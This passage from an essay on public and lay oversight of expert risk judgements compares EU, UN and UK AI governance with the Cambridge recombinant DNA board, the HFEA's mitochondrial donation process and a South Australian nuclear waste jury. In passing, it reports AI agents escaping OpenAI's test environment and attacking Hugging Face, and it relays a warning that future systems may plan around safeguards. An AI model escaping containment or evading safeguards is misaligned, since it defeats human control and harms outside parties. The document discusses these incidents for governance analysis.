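The European Parliament approves the Commission when it takes office, questions its members, and can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote. It cannot dismiss Virkkunen alone or overrule a decision about a particular model. Dismissing the whole Commission is too drastic a response to one badly handled alert, so in practice Parliament has to rely on questions and publicity. The regulation also creates no direct channel from the panel to Parliament, and panel members may not disclose confidential information they learn through their work.

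National governments get more regular information. The AI Office must report to the member states' board on the panel's requests for documents and how it dealt with them. On 18 November, the panel's chair told the board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). But the board only advises the Commission and cannot block its decisions.

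The EU's courts are much better placed to protect companies from too much regulation than to protect the public from too little. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in these courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A member of the public who thought the Commission had wrongly closed an alert would find it much harder to bring a case. The courts normally require people to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which no one can do when a model slightly endangers 450 million people.

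Ordinary citizens have no place in the procedure. The Act does create an Advisory Forum for interested groups, which has 174 members, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2026). In November the forum elected two leaders, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, as the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026) reports. The forum may well tell the Commission things that the scientists miss. But members such as digital rights lawyers and software executives are there for their organisations' knowledge and interests, and do not represent nurses or bus drivers who have never thought much about AI.

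### The United Nations panel

The UN has gone further than the EU in separating scientific advice from power. In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must be relevant to policy, so it can set out options and explain what each might achieve, but it may not tell governments which to choose.

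The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about the agents that left OpenAI's test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel called the incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control of AI, and concluded that stopping it gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. They also report the panel's warning that safeguards designed today may fail once a system can understand them and plan around them.

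A government that accepts these conclusions can no longer treat the end of the July attack as proof that existing controls work. The panel leaves it to each government to decide whether to demand better controls, slow development or accept the risk. The panel has no right to inspect a model or obtain documents from a company, so it has to work from what companies and investigators disclose.

The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the Dialogue to take input from community assemblies and citizens' deliberation, and sent recommendations for the next meeting in July. For now, the public is connected to the panel through governments, not all of which answer to voters.

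### An evaluator inside the British government

The British government tests AI models itself through the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons, and try to defeat the models' safeguards. They can test a model before its release if the developer agrees to give them access.

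The institute publishes research, testing software and some of its results. In December 2024, for instance, it and its American counterpart published an assessment of OpenAI's o1. It holds back details that could help an attacker or that a developer has given it in confidence. It does not certify models as safe.

The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology answers to Parliament for the institute, and a committee of MPs can summon the minister and officials to explain its work. This makes the institute more directly accountable to elected politicians than METR or the EU's panel. But neither the institute nor the minister has a specific legal power to stop a release because of the institute's test results. If an MP asked why a dangerous model was on sale, the minister could truthfully reply that nobody in the department had the power to prevent it. If the institute or the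 minister found something alarming, they could warn the developer, tell the rest of the government or speak publicly.

Like private evaluators, the institute also depends on developers' goodwill for access. Because it is publicly funded, it has no paying client to please, but it answers to a minister who may want to attract AI companies to Britain.

### Does separating advice from decision help?

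The usual defence of these arrangements is that they protect both sides. Experts can report an unwelcome finding without having to answer for what follows. This matters in Brussels because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a fine on OpenAI could worsen relations with Washington. A scientist estimating the danger of a model should not have to consider whether the estimate could lead to tariffs. The separation also makes it harder for politicians to pass responsibility to the experts, because the Commission itself decides whether to leave a model on sale.

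This defence works only if the officials actually make a choice. By the time a question reaches them, specialists may already have settled which risks to study, what counts as good evidence and which responses seem realistic. A commissioner with no training in the subject may find it very hard to do more than approve the result. In the EU, for example, the Commission makes the legal decision to approve a drug, but it almost always follows the European Medicines Agency's scientific opinion and must explain any departure from it in detail. Agreeing is therefore easier, and it may usually be right too, since the scientists know far more about whether a drug works.

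The AI panel's rules create a different problem, because they make closing an alert the easier course for the AI Office. Officials can also influence what the experts work on. The AI Office sets many of the panel's tasks, pays only for those, and told members in November which of its priorities needed their advice. It invited them to suggest other topics, but to discuss these with the office. A panel that spends two years answering officials' questions may never examine an issue that they would prefer to avoid.

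The panel also makes a value judgement before it sends an alert. Article 90 does not specify how probable or how large a risk must be to count as "concrete", so members who agree about the evidence may still vote differently. If 30 of the 60 members want to warn the Commission and 30 do not, the panel sends no alert, and the regulation provides no way to send the views of those who wanted one. The Commission can act without an alert, but it might not know that half of the panel wanted to warn it.

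Some modest changes would strengthen the separation. Parliament and the member states, rather than the panel, could decide in advance how much risk should trigger an alert. The panel could report how its members voted and the minority's best argument, so that officials saw the disagreement. The Commission could publish its reasons for acting on an alert or closing it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Members of Parliament would then have something specific to question Virkkunen about, even if they could not evaluate the model themselves.

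## A citizens' board on genetic engineering: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), faced a scientific dispute over the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique that made modern genetic engineering possible. The council gave the dispute to a board of residents rather than to scientists like those on the EU's panel. The residents spent about a hundred hours on it, and their conditions became law.

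### The research and the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to move a gene from one organism into an unrelated one. They used an enzyme to cut open a small piece of DNA from a bacterium, and the same enzyme to cut a gene out of another organism. The cut ends joined, and the biologists put the combined DNA back into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene each time it divided (Berger, 1978, *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*). Scientists could use the technique to find out what a gene did, and drug companies hoped to use it to make insulin in bacteria.

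Researchers usually inserted the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes where they might reach a "bug that grows in your gut". Berg dropped the plan. Critics feared that altered bacteria could escape on workers' hands or in their intestines and spread a new disease, or crowd out useful microbes. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume them under conditions.

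The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, published guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned a few experiments, such as those using genes for powerful toxins, and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment:

- **P1:** an ordinary biological laboratory.
- **P2:** the same with somewhat stricter precautions.
- **P3:** controlled access, and lower air pressure inside so that air flows in and not out.
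- **P4:** airlocks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of all waste and outgoing air, as in a laboratory for biological warfare research.

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. An "EK2" host was a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory.

Much of this was educated guesswork. The guidelines assumed that DNA from species closer to humans was more dangerous, which Berger says no experiment had confirmed. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH grants, and the only penalty was losing the grant. Park and Thacher (1977) say in *Dealing With Experts* that most members of the committee that wrote the guidelines already used the technique or planned to.

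### Two hearings and a narrow vote

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) recounts that in February 1976 the university announced a public meeting about the building in the classified section of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a later meeting. On 8 June a weekly newspaper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

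The first hearing took place on the day the NIH guidelines came out, and the second on 7 July. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. According to Cambridge Day (2026), people asked whether there was zero risk, and the scientists' answers about probability were poorly received. Vellucci did better when he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his home town of Brookline. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position. People could follow that exchange without knowing any biology because it was about who would bear the risk.

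The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and decided to set up a review board. Work at the lower levels continued. *Current Opinion* (1976), by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, complained that many researchers thought the lower-level work was just as dangerous. It also objected that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

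### Who sat on the board

The council let the city manager, James Sullivan, choose the members. In a letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had turned down two suggestions. One was to seat supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The other was a panel of biologists and geneticists. Sullivan replied that the city had the problem because scientists disagreed, and that it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a view. He also worried about letting people with a stake in the experiments control them.

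He appointed nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chair
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a Catholic hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a programme in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

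None of the members did biological research, but they were not a cross-section of the city. Sullivan picked them himself, without the lottery that later citizens' bodies have often used, and several had experience in medicine or local politics. Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The remaining voting members were four men and four women, with Hayes as chair.

Sullivan asked the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval, and ask the universities for laboratory designs and reports from their biohazard committees. It could not compel anyone to answer, and its findings were only advisory.

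### A hundred hours

The board met twice a week for about four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Some sessions were open and some closed. The witnesses included NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. At MIT, the biologist Phillip Sharp explained to the board what researchers there planned to do.

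The members worked like a jury, hearing both sides and cross-examining the experts. The procedure resembled a science court, except that residents were the judges. Scheffler reports that the members wanted proof that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Scientists also debated the research in public while the board was sitting. At the Cambridge Forum, for example, the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald argued against it.

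Krimsky described the board's reasoning in comments that Park and Thacher printed. He thought that scientists who called the work free of risk had few hard data and relied on analogies, evolutionary theory and large extrapolations. Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a busy laboratory. They noticed that the NIH guidelines focused on germs that spread quickly, although an infection might take years to cause illness. A careful listener could have raised these objections without knowing how to splice a gene. Krimsky was sympathetic to the board, since he had served on it and was close to Science for the People, but scientists who disagreed with him also thought well of its work.

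Other academics rejected lay review altogether. Berger quotes William McGill, the president of Columbia University, who held that only "our best scientific minds" could resolve safety questions, by analysing experimental results. Berger answers that there were too few results for even a rough risk analysis. Scientists largely agreed on the known facts, but supporters and opponents of the research disagreed about whether it should continue until somebody demonstrated a hazard or wait until somebody demonstrated safety. Biologists have no special authority to settle that dispute, which is about inductive risk.

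### Permission with conditions

The board submitted its report on 21 December 1976. It found unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if the laboratories took extra precautions. The council wrote these into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Some concerned the science:

- P3 experiments had to use at least an EK2 host.
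- Laboratories had to check that the host strain was pure, and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, for instance by examining their gut bacteria.

The rest concerned supervision:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual, submit it to the city and train all laboratory staff.
- Its biohazard committee had to include people from several disciplines, a representative of the technicians, and at least one outsider from the community whom the city's Health Policy Board approved.
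- It had to investigate unusual illnesses among its workers and report them to the health commissioner.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and give staff a way to report violations.

The ordinance also banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 with an EK2 host. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city's committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge. The board wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry, register the workers and pay to monitor their health.

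Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Hayes said the board had taken its extra scientific requirements from reports by other groups, and that the EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study. Hayes described the rule as "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher". The board was choosing among experts' proposals, which is a more realistic job for laypeople than devising technical safeguards.

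Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and favoured the research, had only one reservation, that the EK2 rule was stricter than necessary. He told Dalton that "the spirit of the report was good". Wald, who still opposed the research, praised the board for "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Praise from both men is decent evidence that the board had understood the dispute and treated both sides fairly, though it doesn't show that the board's answer was right.

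On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then passed the ordinance 9 to 0. Vellucci voted for it but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

The moratorium had lasted seven months, including two extensions. It had little effect on Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had one. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who expected the rules to slow him down, did important experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory instead.

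### The committee that nearly disappeared

None of the new committee's members had served on the board. Dahl's *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* reports that in December 1977 they invited three former board members and asked them what the committee's role should be. Hayes suggested that the committee inspect laboratories and sit in on the universities' own committees. Krimsky wanted it to promote training and explain the research to residents.

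As public attention faded, the committee almost disappeared. In spring 1979 its chair warned that departures would leave no properly constituted committee to enforce the rules. Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had already repealed them by accident. The mistake came to light in 1980 through a letter from Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city. Biogen preferred strict but settled rules to a fight in a neighbouring town that had none. Sullivan revived the committee, but told it "not to obstruct such activity". The city now hoped for jobs and tax revenue, so it had its own interest in approving the laboratory.

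The council extended the rules to commercial work in 1981. The following year a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer to city officials. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the rules, requires annual permits, allows inspections and bans work at the highest containment level. Companies with permits share the cost of the committee's staff and consultants but do not choose their inspectors. The committee still exists, and Cambridge Day reports that 130 companies hold permits.

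### What happened to the hazard

The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Infectious disease specialists came to agree, almost unanimously, that K12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not settle in a healthy gut and would not become dangerous if given a bit of foreign DNA. Scientists also found signs that bacteria exchange genes in similar ways in nature. In fifty years nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research, according to Cambridge Day.

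The EK2 rule was therefore probably unnecessary, but the board could not have known that in December 1976, and the precaution was a fairly small burden. The good outcome is also weak evidence that the board would have recognised a real danger. If the bacteria had been harmful in a way that no witness suspected, the board's eight members might well have approved the same experiments.

The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had almost completely ignored bioterrorism. Nearly everyone had been thinking about accidents. A lay board tends to consider only the harms its witnesses raise, so an AI board that heard only from specialists in hacking could overlook dangers outside that field.

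### What an AI board would lack

Cambridge had power over the research because the laboratories were in the city and Massachusetts law let towns prevent threats to public health. But the research could cause harm beyond the city's jurisdiction. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, said that "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". Local control is much less suited to frontier AI, because people everywhere can use a model that runs in a distant data centre. A city could refuse to host the data centre, but only a national government, or several, could control who uses the model.

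The evidence was also mostly public. The guidelines appeared in the Federal Register and the experiments in journals, so Wald and Meselson could argue from the same papers. The board could not force the universities to hand over documents, but the universities wanted the moratorium lifted, so they had good reason to cooperate. METR's evaluators at OpenAI, by contrast, had to work with what the company gave them. A citizens' board on AI would need a legal right to documents and advisers with access to the secret ones.

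The moratorium gave the Cambridge board time by pausing the disputed experiments while it worked. A board meeting twice a week could have held about eight sessions between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the start of its release. A board overseeing AI evaluations would need the power to delay a release, or would have to start work long before the model was finished.

Open disagreement among insiders may be the hardest part of the Cambridge case to reproduce. Professors at Harvard and MIT testified against their own universities' plans and kept their jobs. After October's dismissals at OpenAI, employees of frontier developers may be afraid to do the same. Outside critics can speak freely, but most have never examined an unreleased model.

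Containment was also simpler than it is for AI. Low air pressure and weakened bacteria protect against many hazards, including ones that nobody has identified, and *E. coli* cannot recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. After the attack on Hugging Face, an AI board could not assume that a laboratory's containment would hold while the board deliberated.

The conditions on supervision would be easier to copy. The city required the biohazard committees to include technicians, who were the people most likely to see someone break the rules. A legislature could require the same of an AI developer's safety committee, and add an outside member approved by a public body, without waiting for better ways to test the model.

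## A regulator with lay members: mitochondrial donation in Britain

The Cambridge board disbanded once it had reported. Britain has a permanent body with a lay majority, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. From 2011 it dealt with mitochondrial donation, a treatment that gives a child DNA from three people. Its scientific panel named the experiments that researchers had to complete first, and no clinic could lawfully treat anyone until the authority agreed.

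### The technique

Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy. They carry 37 genes, compared with more than 20,000 in the cell's nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause rare, incurable diseases that sometimes kill in childhood. Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' nuclear genes with a donor's healthy mitochondria. In maternal spindle transfer, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from a donor's egg, replaces them with the mother's, and fertilises the egg. In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist fertilises both women's eggs first, then replaces the two packets of chromosomes in the donor's egg with those from the mother's egg. Either method may also transfer a few of the mother's faulty mitochondria, which specialists call carryover.

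A woman with faulty mitochondria could already have a healthy child from a donated egg, but the child would not be genetically hers. Clinics could also test embryos and choose those with few faulty mitochondria, but this does not help a woman whose eggs all contain mostly faulty mitochondria.

### Who sits on the authority

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to decide on funding for research involving them. People with those backgrounds must make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. The HFEA's minutes for March 2026 list nine lay and four professional members at the meeting. A scientist from an unrelated field would count as lay.

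HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) protect the lay majority at meetings. If professionals outnumber lay members in the quorum, the chair may stop a vote. The committee that follows new science can have up to eleven outside experts, who advise but do not vote. The public can attend the authority's ordinary meetings, but the minutes do not usually show how each member voted.

The authority's strength comes from its power to license. Anyone who creates a human embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime. The 1990 Act, as amended, also barred clinics from treating patients with eggs or embryos whose DNA had been altered. In 2008 Parliament changed the law so that it could make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease by approving regulations instead of passing another Act.

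### Experiments to do before treatment

The health secretary asked the HFEA in February 2011 for a review of safety and effectiveness, and the authority convened a small panel of scientists and doctors. The panel reported in April. HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2013) recounts its conclusion that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. But there was little evidence, so the panel advised caution and listed experiments that it considered critical:

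1. Carry out maternal spindle transfer on human eggs and fertilise them with sperm, instead of activating them artificially.
2. Carry out pronuclear transfer on normally fertilised human eggs, and compare the embryos with those from ordinary fertility treatment.
3. Carry out pronuclear transfer in monkeys and show that the offspring are normal.

By 2013 researchers had done the first experiment, using 65 human eggs. About half fertilised abnormally, but the rest developed about as well as untreated eggs. The panel asked for follow-up work. It dropped the third experiment because macaque eggs survived the procedure badly and seemed a poor model for human eggs. It added a requirement to study how two types of mitochondria spread through early embryos and stem cells.

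The panel invited suspicion by dropping its own test, but it published its reasons, so other scientists could dispute them. In the HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014), the panel still listed follow-up work on the first experiment and the results of the second as critical, and it listed merely desirable experiments separately.

In all three reviews, the panel concluded that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. It could just as truthfully have written that it had not seen enough evidence to be certain they were safe, which an MP would probably have taken as advice to wait. The panel's conclusion also grew stronger as people repeated it. In October 2014, panel member Peter Braude told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that the panel had had to report that the treatment was "not unsafe" (*Oral evidence*, 2014). That is a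 claim about the treatment, whereas the panel had written about the evidence it had seen.

### Public consultation and Parliament's vote

Ministers asked the HFEA in 2012 to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation. It held workshops and open meetings, surveyed a representative sample, published an open questionnaire, and spoke to a group of patients. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA announces advice to government on mitochondrial replacement*, the authority found broad support in March 2013, provided that the treatment was safe and carefully regulated. BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report* quotes Lisa Jardine, then chair of the HFEA, as saying that people with worries about safety trusted the experts and the regulator to know when the treatment was ready.

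The government consulted again in early 2014, on the details of draft regulations rather than the principle. The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). Three weeks later the House of Lords defeated an attempt to block them by 280 votes to 48, according to UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015). Members of both houses could vote as they wished.

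Opponents thought the process was rushed. In September 2014, Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP, brought a motion welcoming scientists' calls for more research first (Hansard, 2014). The Commons debate the following February lasted only 90 minutes. In the Lords, Lord Deben wanted a joint committee of both houses to report on safety and legality before any vote (Alton, *Extracts from the debate on the motion moved by Lord Deben*).

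Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) records supporters' replies. The health minister Earl Howe said that one could wait indefinitely without reaching complete certainty, and that some critics were asking for more assurance than doctors have for cancer treatment. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer speaking for himself, agreed that the MPs' 90-minute debate was too short, but he thought they had debated well and asked what anyone would gain from delay.

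The process as a whole was not rushed. Parliament had prepared for this exception in 2008, the panel had reviewed the science three times, and MPs on the science committee had questioned one of the panel's main scientific critics. Parliament's own part was brief, though, and it voted before researchers had finished the critical experiments. That was defensible because the vote left the HFEA to decide whether the remaining results were good enough before authorising any treatment. Earl Howe assured the Lords that the authority would not authorise treatment it considered unsafe.

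### From "not unsafe" to "cautious" use

The panel met again in 2016, this time to advise the HFEA rather than the government. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) reports good progress on the experiments. Embryos from pronuclear transfer were developing well. Carryover of mitochondrial DNA was below 2% in those embryos and below 1% after maternal spindle transfer.

The same studies also strengthened the worry that mitochondria carried over from the mother could multiply, which specialists call reversion. Researchers had grown stem cell lines from the embryos, and the mother's mitochondria grew to a much larger share in one of eight lines in one study, one of five in another, and three of 18 in a third. The share could approach 100%. The panel could not rule out reversion in a child. The results came out in 2016, after Earl Howe had told the Lords that carryover was very low and unlikely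 to cause problems.

The panel recommended that clinics adopt both techniques "cautiously" and in "specific circumstances". It had considered advising everyone to wait until scientists understood reversion better, but thought this too cautious given how much patients needed the treatment. Clinics could use the techniques only if the disease was likely to cause death or serious illness and the patient had no acceptable alternative. The first patients would be women for whom embryo testing was inappropriate or unlikely to work. Clinics should offer them tests during pregnancy and encourage families to take part in long-term follow-up. If the early results were good, clinics could treat other patients.

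The panel had already recommended caution in 2011, when that meant doing more experiments before treating anyone. By 2016, the panel's cautious approach was to treat a few people and watch closely.

HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment* describes the panel's report as the first of four remaining stages:

1. The panel gives its advice.
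2. The authority's board decides whether clinics may apply.
3. One committee judges whether the clinic has the necessary skills and equipment, and another considers each patient.
4. The clinic receives approval and treats the patient.

The HFEA's board agreed in December 2016 to accept applications. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017 and confirmed in February 2018 that it had approved treatment for the first two women.

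To approve treatment for a woman, the Statutory Approvals Committee must find a particular risk of faulty mitochondrial DNA, and a significant risk that a child with the fault would have a serious disability or illness. Three to five members attend, decide by majority and may not abstain. A lawyer and a specialist are usually present to advise them. The committee's membership rules do not require a lay majority. According to the HFEA's minutes for May 2026, its chair is Frances Flinter, a clinical geneticist who served on the 2016 panel. Lay members therefore have firmer control over general policy than over individual cases. That may be reasonable, since much of the work on a case is medical, but which illnesses count as "serious" is not purely a medical question.

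### Who decided how safe was safe enough?

HFEA (2016) explained in its call for submissions that the 2016 panel would consider only scientific evidence, not ethical questions. Yet the panel had to say whether the treatment was safe enough to offer. That is a question of inductive risk, and one possible mistake was to withhold a good treatment.

People disagree about how much the benefit is worth. Mitochondrial donation gives the mother the chance of a healthy child who is genetically hers. It does not cure her, and she could already have a healthy child by adoption or with a donated egg. People who think genetic ties matter little would accept hardly any risk to a child for their sake, while those who think they matter a great deal would find it wrong to make families wait once the evidence was fairly good.

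The biologist Edward Morrow warned that a donor's mitochondria might work badly with the parents' nuclear genes, citing experiments on animals. The panel thought that results from inbred mice and fruit flies had little relevance to humans, but as a precaution it suggested choosing donors whose mitochondrial DNA resembled the mother's. Morrow told MPs that this might not be enough, because a difference of one letter in the DNA could matter. Braude asked whether doctors should tell a patient that she would have to suffer because they could not find the right donor. The patient's suffering is a reason to accept a risk, but it does not show that the risk is small.

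The panel made a similar judgement about heritable harm in 2014, when it considered whether doctors should transfer only male embryos to the womb. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so an unforeseen problem would be less likely to reach later generations. The panel rejected the idea because testing the embryos for sex might damage them, and using only males would halve the number available. In 2016 an American committee proposed that doctors should transfer only male embryos at first. Both groups understood the biology, but the British panel gave more weight to the patients' chances of having a child, relative to effects on descendants, than the American committee did.

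The panel may have been right each time, but nobody had clear responsibility for examining these judgements. The Nuffield Council, an independent body that studies medical ethics, concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it was "adequately proven to be acceptably safe and effective", but left others to decide what proof was adequate. Members of the public trusted the experts and the regulator. The panel left the change in the law to Parliament, and ministers assured Parliament that the HFEA would look after safety. One remedy would be to add ethicists, lawyers and other outsiders to the scientific panel, and have it explain openly how much risk it was accepting and why.

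There are good reasons to divide the work. The panel met five times in 2016 to discuss highly technical results, and many non-scientists would have struggled to contribute. A separate ethical inquiry could meanwhile consider the donor's role and the child's sense of identity. The panel also had to go beyond the data, because MPs could have done little with a bare list of findings about cell lines. Most importantly, the final decision went to the HFEA's board, which had a lay majority, knew about reversion and could have refused. This arrangement resembles Christiano's scheme, in which citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means, except that a minister appoints the lay members.

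That defence depends on the board having treated the panel's threshold as a proposal it was free to reject. The board may have deferred to the panel, whose chair, Andy Greenfield, was also a member of the HFEA. The HFEA's own chair also praised the report warmly before the board had considered it. Neither fact shows that the members failed to think for themselves. They would have found it easier to disagree if the report had separated its findings from the level of risk the panel was willing to accept.

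### The first children

In July 2025 the Newcastle team published its first clinical results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who had begun treatment with pronuclear transfer, seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. By then the HFEA had approved 35 women for treatment.

All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated, and another had epilepsy that cleared up by itself. The doctors did not think faulty mitochondria had caused either problem. In six of the newborns, the level of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood was 95–100% lower than in her fertilised egg. In the other two it was 77–88% lower. The team considered the remaining levels very unlikely to cause disease, but these levels show that the panel had good reason to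 worry about carryover.

These results are encouraging, but doctors cannot rule out a rare harm, or one that appears in middle age, from eight young children. The girls may also pass on any faulty mitochondria, so doctors will not know the full outcome for decades. If the panel has missed a danger, case-by-case approval has at least limited how many families were exposed to it.

### What an AI regulator could copy

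The rules on membership would transfer easily to AI. A law could require an AI authority to draw between a third and a half of its members from the field, and bar anyone who had worked for or funded a developer from chairing it. The authority would then include experts, but the industry's former staff could not outvote everyone else.

Naming the remaining tests would also be useful. Suppose a panel cannot rule out that a new model would help criminals attack hospitals. The panel could list what evaluators must still do, such as repeating the practice attack without the model's safeguards or having a second team try with different tools, instead of reporting that it has found no evidence of danger. It could mark which tests are critical, and the developer could apply for approval once those were complete. A lay member could check the list without knowing how to run the tests.

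The HFEA's panel mostly named experiments without saying in advance what result would be good enough, so when the stem cells gave mixed results, it had to decide then whether to go ahead. An AI authority should set the pass mark before it sees the results, and its lay members should have a say in where it is set.

Case-by-case licences would need more adaptation, since a committee could not approve each of a model's millions of users. It could instead approve types of customer, beginning with vetted security teams and adding others if nothing went wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to customers it selected itself. Under a licence, an outside body would select them and could halt the expansion.

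The HFEA had almost six years between the health secretary's first request and the board's decision, and the techniques changed slowly enough for the panel to follow up its own list. Only about three months separated METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol from the release of Astra. An AI authority would have to write most of its required tests before it knew which model they would apply to, and update them continually.

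Britain's controls also worked because nobody could use the treatment without a licence, and the work needs trained embryologists in premises that inspectors can visit. Patients could still get round the law by going abroad. In 2016 an American doctor announced the birth of a baby after maternal spindle transfer in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". That case involved one family, whereas an AI model released abroad can reach British users the same day.

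A licence for release would also come too late for some of AI's dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. The HFEA licenses embryo research as well as treatment, and it licensed research on pronuclear transfer in 2005, ten years before Parliament allowed the technique for patients. An AI authority would need a similar power over the riskiest training and testing inside companies. Legislators would have to make that work unlawful without a licence, as Parliament did for work with embryos in 1990.

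## A citizens' jury that rejected the expert case: nuclear waste in South Australia

Britain's fertility regulator took its scientists' advice, but a citizens' jury in South Australia rejected an expert case for importing other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds of the roughly 350 jurors opposed the plan outright in November 2016. Some of their reasons concerned the quality of the experts' work, and others would have applied however good it was.

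### The commission's case

South Australia mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. In March 2015 the state government set up the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to examine whether the state should do more in the nuclear industry. Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former governor of the state, led it. In May 2016 the commission reported that South Australia could safely expand its nuclear activities. It said the state could gain large and lasting economic benefits by storing used reactor fuel from abroad and then burying it deep underground, along with some less radioactive waste.

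The expected returns were large for a state that was losing its car factories. In a speech recorded in Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2017), Dennis Hood, who chaired a parliamentary committee on the proposal, gave the commission's figures as roughly A$5 billion of revenue a year for the first 30 years and a state fund that could grow to A$445 billion over 70 years. Hood also found the safety evidence compelling. The national nuclear science agency had told his committee of more than 20,000 shipments without an accident that released radioactive material. There was much less experience of burial, because no country had opened a permanent repository for used fuel by 2016.

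Scarce recommended only preliminary work. He advised the government to define the project in broad terms, ask possible client countries whether they would commit to it, and find out whether the public consented.

### Two juries

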